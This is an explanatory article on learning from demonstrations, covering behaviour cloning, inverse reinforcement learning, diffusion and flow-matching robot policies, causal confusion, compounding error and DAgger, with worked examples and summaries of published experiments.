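# Learning from expert demonstrations: imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning

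## What a demonstration contains and what can be learned from it

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. The demonstrator may be a person driving a car, a surgeon operating a robot arm by remote control, or another computer program. Researchers call the demonstrator an expert when it does the task well, and they call the system that trains on the recordings the learner. The learner can copy what the demonstrator did in each situation, which is usually called imitation learning, or it can infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and then pursue that goal in its own way. Inferring the goal is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts IRL as one kind of imitation learning, while other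 authors call the whole field "apprenticeship learning" or "learning from demonstration".

### A robot, a person and a door

In a simple example, a robot has to reach a door, and a person is standing near the direct path to it. The robot can start at either A or B, and from each it can go straight past the person or go around them.

| Start | Route | Steps | Steps beside the person |
|---|---|---|---|
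| A | short | 3 | 1 |
| A | long | 5 | 0 |
| B | short | 3 | 1 |
| B | detour | 7 | 0 |

A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot and the person are. An action is what the robot does next, in this case a move in some direction. The dynamics of the environment are the rules, possibly involving chance, that determine which state follows. Most of the theory assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. States, actions and dynamics that satisfy this assumption, together with a reward, make up a Markov decision process.

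A trajectory is one run of the task, written as a list of state-action pairs. The short route from A has three pairs: (at A, move forward), (beside the person, move forward) and (past the person, move forward), which brings the robot to the door. The number of steps in a run is its horizon, H, which is 3 for the short route and 5 for the long one. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from the demonstrator. Suppose there are ten successful demonstrations, all starting from A rather than B. Nine take the long route and one takes the short route.

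A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The recordings contain only the results of the demonstrator's policy, so these probabilities have to be estimated. The demonstrator set off on the long route in nine runs out of ten, which suggests a probability of about 0.9 for that action, but with so few runs the true probability could easily be 0.8.

A reward function attaches a number to each state and action, and the theory takes an agent to maximise the total over a run. Let every step cost 1 and every step beside the person cost an extra amount c. The short route from A then earns −3 − c and the long route earns −5, so the long route is better whenever c is above 2. From B the choice is between −3 − c and −7, and the detour is worth it only when c is above 4. (Many papers also shrink each later reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which keeps the total finite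 in runs that never end. Runs to the door do end, and the example leaves the factor out.)

The last term is feature expectation. A feature is a measured quantity, such as steps taken or steps beside the person, and its feature expectation is its average total per run under a policy. In the ten demonstrations, the average number of steps is (9 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 4.8, and the average number of steps beside the person is 1/10 = 0.1. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = w · φ, then a policy's average reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w · μ. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) centres its method on this identity. With c = 3, the demonstrator's average reward is −4.8 − 3 × 0.1 = −5.1. A learner with the same two feature expectations gets the same average reward, whatever the value of c. It can therefore do as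 well as the demonstrator without anyone knowing c, provided that the reward depends only on those two features.

Recordings often don't contain complete state-action pairs. Osa and colleagues point out that when a person teaches a robot by pushing its arm through a movement, the recording includes the positions but not the motor commands that would produce them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use "demonstrations" only for data that include the actions and call sequences of states alone "observations". The demonstrator may also have seen something that the learner's sensors miss. In an example from Osa and colleagues, a person walks around an obstacle that the robot can't detect, and the robot learns to make the same curve even when nothing is in the way.

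### Why people demonstrate instead of writing down the reward

Anyone who programs the door robot through its reward has to choose c, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid brushing past someone. Few people could name a figure, though they make this trade-off every time they cross a crowded room.

A reward function for driving is even harder to specify because a driver trades off many things at once. Abbeel and Ng list some of them: following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, keeping a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. The reward function needs a weight for each. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive but do not believe they could confidently specify the reward for driving well. They add in a footnote that the true reward might be something like "personal happiness", which an algorithm cannot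 use until somebody expresses it as a function of the car's situation. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

A partial reward is easier to write than a complete one. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) consider a car merging onto a congested motorway, with a reward of +1 for an action that reduces the difference between its speed and that of the nearest car in the traffic, and −1 for an action that increases it. This rewards matching the speed of traffic but ignores the gaps to the cars in front and behind, each of which requires another term and more tuning. Recordings of real drivers merging, however, already exist in public traffic datasets.

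Demonstrations are also useful when the reward is clear. In the board game Go, the reward is for winning, but this gives very little guidance to a program that starts from random moves. AlphaGo, which beat a human Go master, therefore first imitated human play and then improved by trial and error. Osa and colleagues see the expert's role in such cases as reducing resource-intensive exploration.

### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

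The simplest way to copy an expert is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same method used to train programs to label photographs. It needs only the recordings, with no map, simulator or trial runs. A clone trained on the ten demonstrations would take the long route at A about nine times in ten.

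The clone has no demonstration to copy at B. A neural network will still produce an action there by generalizing from states it represents as similar, but the recordings can't confirm that this generalization is correct. Even a clone that starts in a familiar state can make small mistakes that carry it into states no demonstration covers, where it makes larger ones. This problem is known as compounding error.

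A robot that has inferred the reward can plan a route from B or from anywhere else, but it needs a map to know that the two routes from B take 3 and 7 steps, because no demonstration contains those figures. IRL methods generally need either the dynamics of the environment or a chance to try things out in it, because the learner has to find out what behaviour each candidate reward would lead to. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. Some versions of IRL work from recordings alone, but they cannot explore behaviour that is absent from the data, which limits how far they can improve on the demonstrations (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*).

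The reward is also harder to determine than the actions. If the demonstrator generally prefers the better route, nine long runs out of ten suggest that c is above 2. Values of 3 and 5 both fit, but when the robot starts from B, a value of 3 sends it straight past the person and a value of 5 sends it on the detour. So the demonstrations at A, read only as a preference for the long route, do not determine what the robot should do at B. Arora and Doshi mention the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any set of recordings because it makes every behaviour optimal. IRL algorithms differ largely in how they choose among the candidate rewards. The exact proportion of nine to one helps narrow the range, and recordings of failed attempts can also help.

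The reasons to accept this trouble are that inferring the reward takes less data and helps in new situations. Abbeel and Ng tested the data advantage on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. A few regions, chosen at random, carried a positive reward that the learner could not see. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. One rival method repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert before and moved at random elsewhere. Two others learned a single rule for choosing actions in each region. With reward inference, the learner came close to the expert's score after a few demonstrations. The method that copied the expert's actions needed far more, and the two that used one rule per region never came close because their rules were too crude to express the expert's behaviour.

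The comparison somewhat favours reward inference. The learner knew the dynamics exactly and could solve the grid exactly, and its features were the same regions the experimenters had used to build the reward. The mimic did not generalise from one cell to the next, as a modern neural network would. The result still shows why reward inference needed less data, since 64 weights describe the goal while a table of actions for the same grid has 16,384 entries.

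Their second experiment used a driving simulator in which the car travelled along a motorway at a fixed speed, faster than all the other traffic. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which gave 1,200 recorded moments per style. The features were the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. In the "nice" style the driver avoided collisions and favoured the right lane; in the "nasty" style the driver hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced every style recognisably. In the nasty style, the car was in collision 11.7% of the time in the demonstration and 13.3% under the learned policy. The learned weight on collisions was positive for the nasty style and negative for the nice one. These methods recover whatever aim the demonstrator had, good or bad. Nobody had specified a true reward, so the policies could not be scored, and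 a person chose each final policy by inspecting the algorithm's candidates.

Stuart Russell's classic argument, which Arora and Doshi retell, is that a reward carries over to a changed environment better than a policy does. A slight change in the dynamics, such as wheels that slip more often, can make a learned policy useless, but the goal stays the same and the robot can plan for it again. If the person by the door moves onto the long route, a clone that has only seen the old arrangement may well walk straight into them, while a robot that has the reward will work out its route again.

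The advantage depends on the task. Osa and colleagues advise asking which description of the behaviour is more compact. For a four-legged robot choosing footholds, a cost function based on terrain features is compact and also applies to new terrain, so researchers inferred the cost function. For tying knots with a surgical robot, a suitable reward function would be complicated and hard to learn, and researchers copied the movements directly.

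### Early work

Surveys commonly trace behaviour cloning to 1988, when Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, described a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network had 29 hidden units, took in a coarse camera image and laser range readings, and drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. It was trained on 1,200 artificial road images rather than on human driving. A program drew each image and calculated the correct turn for it. Pomerleau planned to train the network on a human's driving, but foresaw that accurate driving alone would provide no examples of how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake. Two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported that the network could learn to drive from a person's driving in under five minutes.

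Russell (1998), in the three-page abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the inverse problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour, partly as a way to model humans and animals. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first systematic treatment. They characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing from it. Abbeel and Ng (2004) usefully relaxed the goal by requiring the learner only to perform about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, without having to identify that function.

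### Language models as imitators

Sun and van der Schaar apply the same vocabulary to large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics add that token to the end of the text. If a model is given "The color of the sky" and generates "is" and then "blue", the completed trajectory has a horizon of 2.

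When a developer trains a model on answers that people have written, those answers are demonstrations and the writers are demonstrators. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token the writer chose, given the text before it. This is behaviour cloning, and the objective is the same as for a steering network. Suppose the writer continued a sentence with "is blue". If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and then "blue" a probability of 0.5, it would reproduce that continuation 40% of the time, and training on the example raises that probability.

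Unlike the door robot, a language model has dynamics that are known exactly, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. Only the reward is missing. What developers want, such as helpfulness or the quality of a summary, is about as hard to put into a formula as good driving, but people can write a helpful answer without being able to define one.

Written demonstrations can also omit part of what the expert relied on. If a writer looks up a date before putting it in an answer, the demonstration includes the date but not the lookup. A model trained to copy such answers practices stating dates but not checking them.

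## Recording demonstrations and training a direct copy

Behaviour cloning needs recordings that pair each observation with the action that followed it. What people record, and what they carelessly leave in, can matter as much as the training method.

### Recording the task

Demonstrations for robot arms usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer logs the camera images, joint positions and commands. Cheap set-ups use two copies of the same arm. The operator moves the "leader" arm by hand, and the "follower" arm repeats the movement on the real objects. The log contains the same kind of actions that a policy will later have to produce, but each demonstration requires a robot and an operator for the full length of the task.

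People can record demonstrations without a robot by carrying a hand-held gripper from place to place and doing the task with it. Software then works out the gripper's path from the camera images. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a tenth of such recordings were unusable because the software loses track of the gripper's position in front of surfaces with little texture.

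Ordinary video is the most plentiful source of demonstrations, but it doesn't record actions. According to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, many earlier methods for learning from video relied on an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that leads from one state to the next. A robot can train such a model on its own movements and use it to fill in the missing actions. Even then, a human hand differs from a robot's gripper. Video of people can teach a network to recognise objects and track their motion, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Physical AI* that using those visual features on a robot still requires robot data or some other way of connecting them to the robot's actions.

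Anyone with a limited budget also has to choose between repeating the task in one place and moving to new ones. Lin and colleagues studied this choice with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test runs on real robots, mainly on pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. In the central experiment, they recorded demonstrations in 32 places, each with its own bottle or mouse. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of these place-object pairs, with varying numbers of repeats, and tested every policy in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each stage of the task, and a computer randomly chose which policy ran next.

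The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of pairs, so each doubling of the pairs cut the shortfall by about the same proportion. Repeats stopped helping after about 50 per pair. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations. Lin and colleagues then used 32 pairs with 50 repeats each to train policies for folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of runs in new places.

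Getting from there to a near-perfect score appears to require much more data. The fitted curve for the mouse task reaches 0.99 at 1,191 pairs, although each curve is based on only six points and nobody has tested the forecast. The recordings alone were not enough for the water-pouring policy, which scored 0.90 with an image network already trained on a large collection of photographs and 0.03 with one trained from scratch.

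### Fitting the policy

Write o for an observation, a for the recorded action, and π(a | o) for the probability that the policy gives to that action. Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy to minimise the average negative log-likelihood over the N recorded pairs:

L = −(1/N) Σ log π(a | o)

At the start, A, nine of the ten demonstrations take the long route and one takes the short one. If the policy gives the long route a probability p, the average loss on that choice is −(0.9 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p)). This is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.47 at p = 0.99. The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, the proportion of demonstrations that take the long route. It is higher at p = 0.99 because the policy then gives the short route a probability of only 0.01, so the one short run has a loss of −ln 0.01 = 4.6.

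Steering angles and joint positions are continuous. The simplest way to model them is to have the network output a single value μ(o) and assume that recorded actions are normally distributed around it with a fixed standard deviation σ. The negative log-likelihood is then (a − μ(o))² / (2σ²) plus a constant, so minimising it means minimising the squared error. Researchers call this a regression policy. With enough data, its best output in each situation is the mean of the actions people took there.

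Loss on examples held back from training, the usual measure of a supervised model, is a poor guide to how well a cloned policy performs. Lin and colleagues found that squared error on held-out demonstrations often failed to track success on the robot. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that had the same held-out error but clearly different success rates. The error is an average over situations the demonstrator reached, while success depends on the situations the policy reaches. Success also depends on a few moments, such as closing a gripper, that make up a tiny share of the frames.

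### Two good routes that average into a bad one

Suppose the person stands in the middle of the corridor, with room to pass on both sides, and the robot's action is a steering angle. The operator steers 30° to the left in five demonstrations and 30° to the right in the other five. A regression policy minimizes its squared error by steering straight ahead, into the person. That angle is 30° off from every recording, so the mean squared error is 900. Steering 30° to the right matches half the recordings exactly but misses the rest by 60°, so its mean squared error is 1,800.

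One way to avoid this is to divide the angles into bins and predict a probability for each, which gives 0.5 for left and 0.5 for right. This becomes impractical for an arm, since ten bins for each of six joints make a million combinations. A policy that samples a new action at every step may also go left, then right, then left again. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) saw one earlier method switch back and forth like this in a task where a robot has to push a T-shaped block from one side or the other.

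Their own method borrows from image generators. During training, the computer takes a recorded sequence of actions A, adds random noise ε of strength k, and has a network predict the noise from the noisy sequence and the camera images O. The loss is the squared error between the true noise and the prediction:

L = ‖ε − ε̂(O, A + ε, k)‖²

To act, the policy starts from pure noise, subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. On the real robot Chi and colleagues used ten such rounds, which took a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card. A start that happens to lie nearer to "left" gets pulled towards the left-hand route, and one nearer to "right" towards the right-hand route. Because the policy produces several future actions at once, it also keeps to a side for a while. (Producing actions in chunks also affects how far a clone drifts off course.)

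Flow matching, which many newer robot models use, replaces the rounds of denoising with a straight path from random noise z to the recorded action a. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point I = t·a + (1 − t)·z moves along this path at velocity a − z. A network learns to predict this velocity from I, t and the observation. To act, the policy starts at a random z and follows the predicted velocities.

The network still minimises a squared error, so it still averages, but now over the possible velocities at a point on the path. Suppose the path is at 10° to the right halfway along, at t = 0.5. It may have started from noise at −10° and be heading to +30°, with a velocity of 40, or it may have started from noise at +50° and be heading to −30°, with a velocity of −80. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20°, the first case is about twenty times as likely. The average velocity is then about +34,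 which moves the action towards the right-hand route. At 10° to the left, the same calculation gives a velocity to the left. The random start therefore determines the route, as *MARS Policy* (2026) also explains, and a regression policy has no random start.

In simulation, Diffusion Policy approached the T-shaped block from the left and the right about equally often and kept to one side within each run. Trained on 136 demonstrations with a real robot, it succeeded in 95% of runs, while the best versions of two older methods succeeded in 20% and 0%. Across 15 tasks, Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9% in success rate over the older methods.

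Pan and colleagues found little evidence, across 28 common benchmarks, that this lead comes from handling several routes. Earlier comparisons had generally given the diffusion policy a newer and larger network than its rivals. When they trained the same networks by plain regression, the results were about equal on most tasks. Flow matching kept a clear lead only on a few tasks that require high precision, such as inserting a part.

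They also looked for the separate routes directly. At moments where two choices seemed equally good, they drew many actions from a flow policy and found that the actions formed a single cluster. They then replaced each action with the average of 64 draws, which should have greatly reduced success if the policy had learned distinct routes. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on the block-pushing task and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task.

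The likely reason is that a few hundred demonstrations cover the space of possible camera images so thinly that the data almost never contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same image. In the corridor, the robot may have pointed slightly to the left in the runs that went left, and a regression network can learn to predict the route from such a difference. Pan and colleagues agree that regression collapses to the middle when both routes occur in the same situation, but the corridor example represents the usual benchmarks poorly. They matched the performance of flow matching with a policy that makes only two passes through the network, is trained with some noise, and never learns a distribution over actions. They attribute its success to more plausible actions in situations slightly outside the demonstrations.

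### From 12 to 200 demonstrations

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) studied which policy a small laboratory should train and how many demonstrations it should record, using an arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The task was to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. One operator used a leader arm to record 225 demonstrations, each about 17 seconds long. Cowling set 25 aside and used the other 200 to make sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, with each larger set containing all the smaller ones.

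Cowling trained four policies on these sets. ACT is a transformer, the network design behind language models, and predicts 100 actions at a time. ACT and Diffusion Policy both started without any robot training. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Both had already been trained on data from other robots. π0.5 is much larger than SmolVLA, with about 4 billion weights. Cowling trained most combinations several times with different random seeds and tested each trained model on the same ten arrangements of the balls, for a total of 1,340 scored episodes. The table shows successes in the main comparison.

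| Policy and recipe | 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5, action part trained in full | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| π0.5, small adapters only | 1/30 | 2/30 | 1/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses trimmed | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |
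| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 0/20 | 1/20 | 0/20 | 0/30 | 2/20 |

With 12 or 25 demonstrations, π0.5 did far better than ACT, as expected from its earlier training on other robots. With more demonstrations, π0.5's success rate stayed near 70% while ACT's rose above it. In recordings of the test runs, ACT trained on 12 demonstrations closed its gripper in the wrong place in 47 of 60 episodes. With 25 and 50 it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip, and with 100 it reached the ball in 59 of 60 episodes and delivered it nearly every time. From 25 demonstrations upward, π0.5 reached the ball in 37 or 38 of 40 episodes but still sometimes dropped it or knocked it away.

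The two π0.5 recipes differed only in which weights changed during training. The first used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, here equal to 0.07% of the model. It succeeded in 4 of 110 episodes. The second trained the whole part of the model that produces actions, about 17% of the weights, and succeeded in 130 of 200. That difference is larger than the effect of increasing the demonstrations from 12 to 200 for any policy except ACT. Testing only the first recipe would have made π0.5 look useless on this arm. Adapters may still work with other settings, since a tenfold learning rate took one adapter model from 0 to 5 successes in 10.

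Cowling also measured how reliable such counts are. When the same trained model ran twice on the same ten arrangements, the number of successes differed by two on average, and a third of the arrangements changed outcome. Two sets of ten episodes must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. ACT's leads of 18 percentage points at 100 demonstrations and 15 at 200, over 40 episodes each, are therefore unproven.

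The results are also harder to interpret because every recipe ran for a fixed number of steps, so a larger set meant fewer passes over each recording. π0.5 trained on each frame about 31 times with 12 demonstrations and about twice with 200. Its plateau may be a real ceiling or the result of too little training, and we can't tell which from this experiment. The study also covers only one task, one arm and one operator, who knew which policy was running, and the policies ran on different days in different light. Cowling recommends fine-tuning a pretrained model with fewer than about 50 demonstrations and trying ACT as a baseline with 100 or more. This seems a sensible starting point for similar arms, but the evidence for fine-tuning with few demonstrations is much stronger than the evidence for trying ACT with more.

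### Learning to stand still

The two Diffusion Policy rows in the table come from the same demonstrations. In the original recordings, the operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving. With Diffusion Policy trained on these recordings, the arm never started moving in 106 of 110 episodes. The motors held it near its starting position because the policy's commands kept it there. Cowling cut the pause from the start of every recording, which removed 17% of the frames, and trained again. The arm then failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes, and nine of those failures came from training on 12 demonstrations. As a control, a new model trained on the uncut recordings failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes.

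This is expected under the likelihood loss. At 30 frames per second, a 2.8-second pause gives 84 frames in which the arm is at rest and the recorded action is to stay, then one in which the recorded action is to leave. A single-step clone would learn to leave with a probability of about 1/85 per frame. If it sampled actions from its learned distribution, it would leave after about 3 seconds on average, but if it always took the most probable action, it would never leave.

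Chi and colleagues had argued that predicting a sequence of actions protects a policy from this, since the sequence can reach past the pause. Cowling's Diffusion Policy predicted 1.6 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the typical pause, so at the start of most recordings it was trained only to stay still. SmolVLA predicted almost the same distance ahead and failed to start in 94 of 200 episodes, while ACT predicted 3.3 seconds ahead and always started. But prediction length doesn't explain why π0.5, which predicted no further ahead than SmolVLA, never froze, or why two Diffusion Policy models trained on untrimmed recordings in a slightly different training run started more often than not. The full cause is unclear, but trimming takes little effort, and Cowling notes that the developers of OpenVLA, another robot model, had to filter out near-motionless actions for the same reason.

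### Copying a correlate instead of the cause

Neither camera recorded the reason Cowling's operator started moving when they did. Clones also go wrong when the recording contains too much, because training teaches them to use anything that helps predict the action, including things the demonstrator ignored.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of extra information making a clone worse. A car's camera records both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on almost exactly when the driver is braking, so a network can predict braking very well from the light alone. When this network drives, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian because the light is off, and the light stays off until the network brakes. Covering the dashboard during training forces the network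 to learn from the pedestrian instead.

The demonstrator's previous action can mislead a policy in the same way as the brake light, and this problem is more common. Suppose a driver changes action once every five seconds and the camera records 30 frames a second. Repeating the previous action is right in 149 frames out of 150, or 99.3% of the time, and the one error falls in the frame where the driver reacted to something. A policy that is given its own recent past can learn to repeat the previous action even if the images contain no special signal.

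De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input of clones in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, in some cases as a small digit in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the clone given the digit predicted held-out expert actions better than the clone without it, but scored worse when it played. They found the same pattern in driving results from another group. A simulated car given its own past positions had a lower prediction error than one without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99), but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collisions varied widely between runs.

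In the language of causal inference, the clone learns p(action | observation), but it should learn p(action | do(observation)), which is what the expert would do if someone set the observation by hand. Switching the brake light on by hand, for example, would soon show that it doesn't affect what the driver does. Recordings alone generally cannot show which inputs affect the expert's actions, so de Haan and colleagues added experiments. They first trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs, by hiding inputs at random and marking which ones were hidden. They then let the network drive or play with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the most reward. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, too many to try, so the method gives each input its own score, fitted to the results of the runs so far.

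On the two control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of runs. It needs either a reward for each run or an expert who will answer questions, and asking the expert failed on the Atari games. It also needs inputs that cleanly separate causes from correlates, which raw images don't provide. De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the problem in realistic driving but the solution only in simple simulations.

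Later researchers mostly addressed particular shortcuts. Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, addressed only the habit of repeating the previous action, which let them work from recordings without trial runs. They later gave extra weight to the frames in which the action changes, the one in 150 that the shortcut gets wrong. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) discourages dependence on accidental cues in general, also without trial runs, but doesn't determine which inputs are causes. An experimenter can usually choose where a run starts, and Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, used those choices to work out which inputs to hide from the clone.

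Withholding the input that a policy copies may not be enough to fix the problem. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a flight policy that copied its last velocity command. When the developers withheld the command, the policy instead used the aircraft's measured velocity, which carries nearly the same information.

The correlate can also be part of the scenery. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf sideways, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to go with the sideways pull. Against a white background, the policy often pulled sideways even with a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded in only 44% of runs. After the researchers estimated which demonstrations were causing the failures and rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%. Large vision-language-action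 models can likewise tie a task to the camera angle or lighting that accompanied it in training. One remedy in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) is to add artificial views of the same scene. The variety that Lin and colleagues recommend probably helps partly because a background that changes between recordings doesn't predict the action.

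*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem that varied data does not prevent. The aim is to improve a finished robot policy without retraining it. A person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and a small second network learns the difference between the person's action and the policy's. If the policy steers at 10° and the person at 30°, the target is +20°. If the small network is also given the policy's action as an input, it can learn to predict the full 30° from the camera images and subtract the 10°. Guo and colleagues proved that this is mathematically the same problem as cloning the person from scratch. The small network then has to learn the whole task from a handful of corrections, and no amount of data removes the shortcut.

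To solve this, they withhold the policy's action from the small network. With two hours of human corrections, success at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10% to 53%. They describe causal confusion in general as a continuing hazard, because each known instance has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another. Some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and attribute the problem to the same feedback that produces compounding error.

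## Keeping the copy on course when it acts for itself

Once a clone acts for itself, small mistakes can compound and carry it away from the states in the demonstrations. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how fast these mistakes can add up.

### From one mistake to a lost run

Suppose that a clone chooses differently from the expert 1% of the time in the situations the expert reaches. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In the other 63% of runs, the number of wrong steps depends on whether the clone recovers. If it always returns to its course at once, it makes one wrong step per run on average. In the worst case, it never recovers, and every step after the first mistake is also wrong. Step t is then wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to an average of about 37 wrong steps per 100-step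 run.

For a small error rate ε, the probability of having gone wrong by step t is roughly εt, so the expected number of steps lost over a run of H steps is roughly εH²/2. At an error rate of 0.1%, the clone loses an average of 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. A longer run gives the clone more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil. Ross and Bagnell's general bound on the added loss is H²ε, and in some problems the loss does grow with the square of the horizon.

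### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
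3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and go back to step 2.

If the door robot drifts towards the person, the expert labels that state "steer away", and the next policy is trained on an example that the original demonstrations lacked. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

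The guarantee depends on how easily the expert could repair a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the learner's error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. The argument starts with a run in which the expert takes every step, then hands the steps to the learner one at a time, from first to last. Each handover changes the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step. The average probability of disagreement is ε, and each disagreement adds at most u, so after H handovers the extra cost is at most uHε.

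With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 1 if a mistake loses one step, as when a robot drifts half a metre off course, and 5 if it loses five. If the expert can't undo the mistake at all, as when the robot has knocked the person over, u may be as large as H, and the bound is H²ε again.

Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger produces a policy that meets this bound, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH. In their result, ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. If the network is too simple to imitate the expert in those states, more rounds won't make ε small.

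One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and a simple controller learned to compute the steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel picture. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Plain cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

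In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its runs never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. Ross and colleagues found that players trained over several rounds eventually learned to get free, because they had been stuck in earlier rounds and the expert had labelled those moments.

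Fifteen laps of the kart game require about 15,000 steering labels, which the person has to give while the learner drives. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Interventions* that people labelling this way respond late and then over-correct, because their steering has no effect on the car. Many of the labels are also for states that a good driver would never enter. Labels are much easier to get when the expert is a program, as in the Mario experiment. On-policy distillation also benefits from this, since the expert is a stronger language model that scores text the learner has written.

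A person can also supervise the robot as it runs. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), they watch the robot, take over when it is about to go wrong, and return control once it is safe. The method adds only the stretches under human control to the training data. Spencer and colleagues' method also uses the rest of the run, treating the learner's behaviour as good enough wherever the person let it continue and as bad just before a takeover. In simulated and real driving, a car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control (about one minute). That minute doesn't include the time the person spent watching, ready to intervene.

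### When the quadratic penalty disappears

The H²ε bound takes the error rate per step as given. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra instead asked how often a clone would go wrong after training on a given number of complete runs. They found that the quadratic penalty disappears for deterministic experts, which always take the same action in the same state, if some other conditions hold.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose the learner has 1,000 recorded runs and a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. The expert's policy gives every recorded action a probability of 1, so its log loss is zero. If the other candidates are deterministic too, any of them with zero loss must also match every step of every recording. A policy that departs from the expert in more than 1.7% of runs has less than a 1 in 25 million chance of matching all 1,000 recordings, so the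 chance that any such policy among the million matches them all is below 4%. The learner will therefore almost certainly pick a policy that follows the expert exactly in at least 98.3% of runs.

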